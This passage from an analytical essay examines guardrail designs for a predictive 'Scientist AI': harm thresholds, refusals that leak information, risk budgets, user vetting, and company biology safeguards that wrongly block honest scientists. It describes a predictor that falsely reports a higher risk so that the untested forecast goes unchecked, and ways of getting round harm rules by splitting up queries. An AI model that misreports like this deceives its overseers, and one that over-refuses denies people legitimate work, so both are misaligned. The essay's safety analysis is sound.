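The 2026 paper therefore requires developers to give questions about harm at least a set share of the weight in training, including every query whose released answer could change the probability of H. A developer who left these questions out, hoping for a predictor that couldn't help anyone plan, would leave the guardrail without reliable predictions of harm. The developer could train a second, more limited predictor for the public, but the one behind the guardrail would still be able to answer these questions, so a refusal rule can control only what the public receives.

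The designers intend wider uses for the same ability. In an example from Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, an AI agent proposes installing a software patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to repair the fault, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness, and ordinary software compares these estimates with limits that people have set. The system can then go ahead, request a different plan, pass the decision to a person or fall back on a safer option.

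These are the same queries the planning loop uses, but they are used to veto actions instead of choosing them. Someone who could read the harm estimates for many actions could pick the most harmful one. The system's operator would have to protect the guardrail's harm estimates at least as carefully as the system's ordinary answers.

### A prediction for each possible response

Action-conditional answers can also help with self-fulfilling predictions. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is over 70%. Some patients have a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. A forecast above 70% is far too high for these patients, because they then get the extra care and only 20% of them die. If the forecast is 70% or less, they don't get it and 90% of them die. A predictor that optimizes only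 for accuracy does best by forecasting exactly 70%, the closest it can get to 90% without triggering the care that would save most of these patients.

The scaffold in Scientist AI could make the same mistake. As with the council's bridge, no forecast stays correct once it is released, and the fallback would select the closest one, 70%, unless a safety criterion ruled it out.

As with the radiotherapy patients, the remedy is to make a separate prediction for each response the hospital could make. Once the question specifies the response, the prediction can no longer be self-fulfilling or self-defeating. The honest answers here are 90% and 20%, so the hospital can see what to do.

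This creates a new problem. The hospital will choose only one response, so only one of the two predictions will be tested, and the predictor can influence which. Under a common scoring rule, the predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happened. An honest forecast of a 90% risk scores −0.33 on average and an honest forecast of a 20% risk scores −0.50, because the first outcome is easier to predict. The predictor therefore does best by truthfully reporting a 90% risk without extra care and falsely reporting an even higher risk with it. The hospital then withholds the care, and nobody finds out that the second forecast was false. Hudson cites a 2010 proof by Othman and Sandholm that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this when there is a single predictor and the decision-maker always picks the option that looks best.

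Hudson proposes using two or more predictors and scoring each by how much it outperforms the others. Suppose two predictors both forecast that 95% of the patients would die with extra care, when the honest forecast is 20%. If either one switches to 20% and the hospital acts on the more favourable forecast, the hospital gives the care. The honest predictor then scores −0.50 on average, and the other about −2.41. A predictor gains nothing by steering the hospital towards an easily predicted outcome, because that raises every predictor's score equally.

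Hudson tested this training in a small simulation with eight possible actions and eight outcomes. The models became more accurate across all the actions, and the decision-maker did better. With ordinary training, this accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply. The proof assumes that all the predictors have the same information, which may not be true in practice.

A predictor trained as Bengio and colleagues intend, with no reward for the effects of its answers, would have no incentive to favor the 90% outcome. But it would still need to be right about the response the hospital doesn't choose. Fornasiere and colleagues describe a related difficulty in training, where the system has to estimate what would happen if it gave other answers. They call getting those estimates right an open problem.

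### Deciding what counts as harm

The 2026 paper's examples of H are large-scale harms. In one, the system has reduced people's ability to inspect it or shut it down. In another, it has helped one actor accumulate money, computing power or political influence beyond a set limit. In a third, a given number of a chatbot's users have suffered severe mental-health harm. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of H to people and call it a very difficult normative question. They add that a definition that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own.

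They argue that H needn't be perfect for their theorem, which concerns dangers from the predictor itself. Imperfections in H matter more when the danger comes from the operator, because the harm rule permits whatever the designers leave out. None of the three examples covers the seed trader who plans to buy up the seed in ten villages. A much wider definition, such as "someone ends up worse off", would cover the trader, but also a farmer whose good harvest lowers the price of the neighbours' maize.

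A predictor that understands language can help a little with vague definitions. If a phrase in H has several plausible meanings, the predictor can spread its probability over all of them, so that a dangerous reading raises the estimate even if it is not the most likely one. This errs on the side of refusing, which hurts people whose honest questions fall near the edge of the definition.

The formula also has no term for benefits. An answer that could lead to a cure for kidney stones faces the same threshold as one that would settle a bet. The comparison with withholding works best when nothing happens after a refusal, and Bengio and colleagues say the threshold needs separate analysis where refusing carries its own risks. The doctor choosing a dose for an 85-year-old with failing kidneys must prescribe something whether or not the predictor answers. A good answer makes the patient's death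 less likely, so it passes easily if H includes that death, but if H covers only chemical weapons, the calculation leaves out the patient's risk.

### What a refusal reveals

Under the harm rule, whether the scaffold refuses can depend on the answer, so the asker may learn something about the answer from a refusal.

Suppose a battery company asks how 10,000 possible electrolytes would perform, and H is that a battery catches fire. Five per cent of the electrolytes would cause fires. The scaffold withholds its answers for 90% of those and, by mistake, for 5% of the rest. The company gets 925 refusals, and 450 of the refused electrolytes, or 49%, would cause fires. Before asking, the company knew only that each electrolyte had a 5% chance of causing a fire. It can now rule out all 925, and a firelighter manufacturer might use the same list to look for electrolytes that ignite.

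If a refusal reveals as much as the answer would, H is equally likely either way, so the formula gives an increase of zero and the scaffold releases the answer. This makes sense for a single query, because withholding the answer would protect nothing. But the harm is still greater than if the scaffold had refused to discuss any of the electrolytes.

The own-action rule refuses every query of a certain form, whatever the answer would have been, so a refusal doesn't reveal the answer. To get the same protection from the harm rule, designers would have to withhold answers about whole subjects, including harmless ones. Withholding less would let them answer more honest questions, but their refusals would reveal more.

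### Answers that add up

A set of answers can be dangerous even if each one passes the test. Suppose an operator asks 1,110 questions, as the farmer did over a season, and each answer raises the log-odds of H by 0.005. With a threshold of 0.5, the predictor would not come close to withholding any single answer. If the effects add, the total increase is 5.55, which raises the probability of H from 0.001 to about 0.20.

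The effects of separate answers might overlap and do less harm together than the sum of their individual harms, or reinforce one another and do more. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit, on the harm from the whole series of released answers compared with refusing everything. They acknowledge that applying the threshold to each answer doesn't guarantee that the series stays within this limit. Even a perfectly honest predictor could exceed it, so someone has to check or assume that it won't for each kind of harm and each way of using the system.

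They mention a risk budget as one option. The scaffold adds up the increase in risk from each answer it releases and stops when the total reaches a limit. The scaffold has to keep the record because the predictor has no memory. With a limit of 2, an operator whose answers each add 0.005 would reach it after 400 of the 1,110.

Bengio and colleagues leave the details to future work, and one of the harder ones is whether users should share a budget or each have their own. A few busy laboratories could use up a shared budget for everybody else. Individual budgets would require the scaffold to identify who is asking and which users are working together. In *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy*, Tang, Jin and colleagues (2024) raise a similar concern about AI agents that do scientific work, since a user can request parts that are innocuous separately and harmful together. They propose training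 and licensing users and regularly auditing the logs. A rule that tracks expected harm across questions therefore already needs some of the information used by a rule based on who is asking.

### One prediction for safety and for harm

Even a perfect forecast of what a molecule does may not be enough for a guardrail to determine whether to release that forecast. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) described a case from their own company in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. The company designed possible drugs with software that used a model's toxicity predictions to avoid dangerous molecules. As an exercise for a security conference, the team reversed the model's role so that the software favoured toxicity. The software soon proposed many molecules that the model rated as highly toxic, though the team made none of them.

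The predictions were equally useful for both purposes. Only the direction of the search had changed, and the people running it chose that direction, just as the farmer and the plant breeder made different plans from the same three numbers. The question "How toxic is this molecule?" doesn't mention an action, so the own-action rule would probably allow it. A harm rule that blocked it would also deprive drug designers of a tool they use to protect patients.

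An asker's purpose isn't always clear, even when they state it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A question about those components could have come from a drug developer or a poisoner, and the true answer would have been the same for both.

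A guardrail can allow for this only by estimating who is likely to be asking. Suppose H has a background probability of 0.001, and one asker in 1,000 would use the answer to bring H about. Releasing the answer to an unknown asker raises the probability to about 0.002, which is the increase of 0.69 in the first example. If vetting keeps out nine in ten of the people who would misuse the answer, releasing it to a vetted asker raises the probability only to about 0.0011, an increase of roughly 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the scaffold would refuse the unknown asker but answer the vetted one. The harm rule then needs a record of who has passed the vetting, which it can include in the context, c.

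### Vetting the people who ask

LawZero expects that access to Scientist AI will need to be restricted, but Fornasiere and colleagues don't say who should have access or how to vet them. AI companies have had to decide this for their current models, especially in biology.

OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims. The programme offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that already have an agreement with the company, after a review that includes their biosafety and security controls.

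In April 2026 OpenAI went further with GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026), OpenAI released it first to selected business customers. It reserved the model for organisations that work on improving human health, do legitimate research and have strong security. That September, OpenAI opened it to eligible organisations worldwide, according to an update to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes separate access for vetted developers and government partners who work on defences against biological threats.

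OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which covers the company's general models, illustrates what vetting involves. An applicant has to prove its identity and show that the research fits its institution's mission. It may then use the models only for the purposes in its approved application. It also has to report suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours, name someone to watch for threats from its own staff, and maintain controls such as regular access reviews and, where appropriate, background checks. OpenAI can suspend access at any time.

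Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals in the field access to several Claude models with more permissive safeguards for biology. Anthropic also told applicants to a grant programme for rare disease research that projects likely to trigger its biology filters might be eligible for exemptions.

Identity is hard to check at scale, however. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reports that the company turned both models off for everyone because it couldn't reliably verify nationality in real time. The order arose from cybersecurity concerns, but people with ordinary questions about maize also lost access. The government lifted the restrictions a few weeks later.

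### Honest scientists who get refused

Fable 5 is also the best-documented case of a company deliberately refusing legitimate scientific questions. Anthropic launched it with almost all biology queries blocked. The company judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed everyone's access by weeks or months. A classifier, a smaller AI system, checked each request and sent the blocked ones to a less capable model. Anthropic knew that this would block requests from many legitimate users. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers.

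In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it. In the company's tests, the retrained classifier diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. Most of the improvement was in everyday health questions, education and clinical work. Fable 5 still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic said the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

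The 85% drop covers all diversions, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of the remaining ones affect honest users. In outside tests by Tu and colleagues, two later Claude models refused more than half the time. The tests used one set of difficult tasks, so that rate may not be typical, but it suggests that the problem continued after the August update.

Some wrongful blocking is unavoidable when malicious requests are rare. Suppose ten in every million biology questions come from someone planning harm. A classifier that catches 99% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the honest ones would block about 10,000 honest questions per million asked, or roughly 1,000 for each malicious one it catches. Anthropic's classifier also has a deliberate safety margin, so it blocks some requests that are very probably harmless.

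Users lose less if a blocked question is sent to a weaker model than if they get "no prediction". A student who wants to know how a virus copies itself will hardly notice the difference between the weaker model's answer and the stronger one's. But the weaker model may be no use for questions at the edge of what is known, which are the ones scientists have most reason to ask the stronger model.

### What a vetted operator could still do

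An operator with bad intentions who passes the vetting gets the same fuller access as everyone else in the programme. If the programme has 10,000 members and one in 10,000 would misuse it, as in the calculation above, it contains about one such person. That person can run the whole planning loop on their own options without rephrasing any questions.

The company then has to notice misuse. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, citing The New York Times, reports that Anthropic cut off several researchers who had concealed their location and the purpose of their work. Anthropic doesn't know whether they meant any harm. Their concealment helped Anthropic notice them, but a vetted employee of a real laboratory has much less to conceal. This is presumably why OpenAI's terms require its customers to monitor their own staff. A colleague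 who knows what the laboratory is supposed to be working on may notice a strange series of questions that a classifier would miss.

The approaches compare as follows.

| Rule | What an honest scientist loses | What a vetted operator with bad aims can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Own-action | Direct answers about their own options | Ask about someone else's options |
| Harm | Answers on or near dangerous subjects | Plan any harm the designers left out of H, or collect answers that each pass |
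| Identity | Little once approved, but all the restricted answers if not | Ask anything the programme allows until somebody notices |
| Harm and identity together | Some answers near dangerous subjects, and more of them without approval | Plan harms left out of H, or stay below a limit that is higher for approved users |

The own-action and identity rules treat experts in opposite ways. The own-action rule refuses a kidney surgeon because of the surgeon's qualification and hospital post, but these also make the surgeon an ideal candidate for vetting under the identity rule. The historian of medicine, whom the own-action rule favours, might not pass that vetting.

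Vetting also favours people who belong to large institutions. A university already has a biosafety committee and a security office, and can name someone to watch for insider threats. A retired chemist, a researcher at a small college or a patients' group studying a rare disease may have a good question but lack these resources. Unless they can get an exemption, they lose access to far more answers than the university does. They fare better under the harm rule as long as their subject is safe. For example, a farmer can get an answer about irrigation without being vetted.

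A harm rule with a narrow H would do little damage in most of the fields that the own-action rule damages most. It would let engineers compare beams, battery designers compare chargers and doctors compare treatments, because almost none of those answers affect the chance of a catastrophe. It would mainly hinder toxicologists, virologists and others whose ordinary work resembles what the predictor's designers fear, and vetting can reduce the restrictions on those who qualify.

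The seed trader remains a problem, because the trader may run a registered company with a good reason to forecast demand for seed and could pass any check designed to keep out people who want to make weapons. A guardrail would stop the plan only if H included something like driving up the price of seed after a failed sowing. The designers would then have to say how large a price rise counts as harm, a question governments usually settle through competition law.
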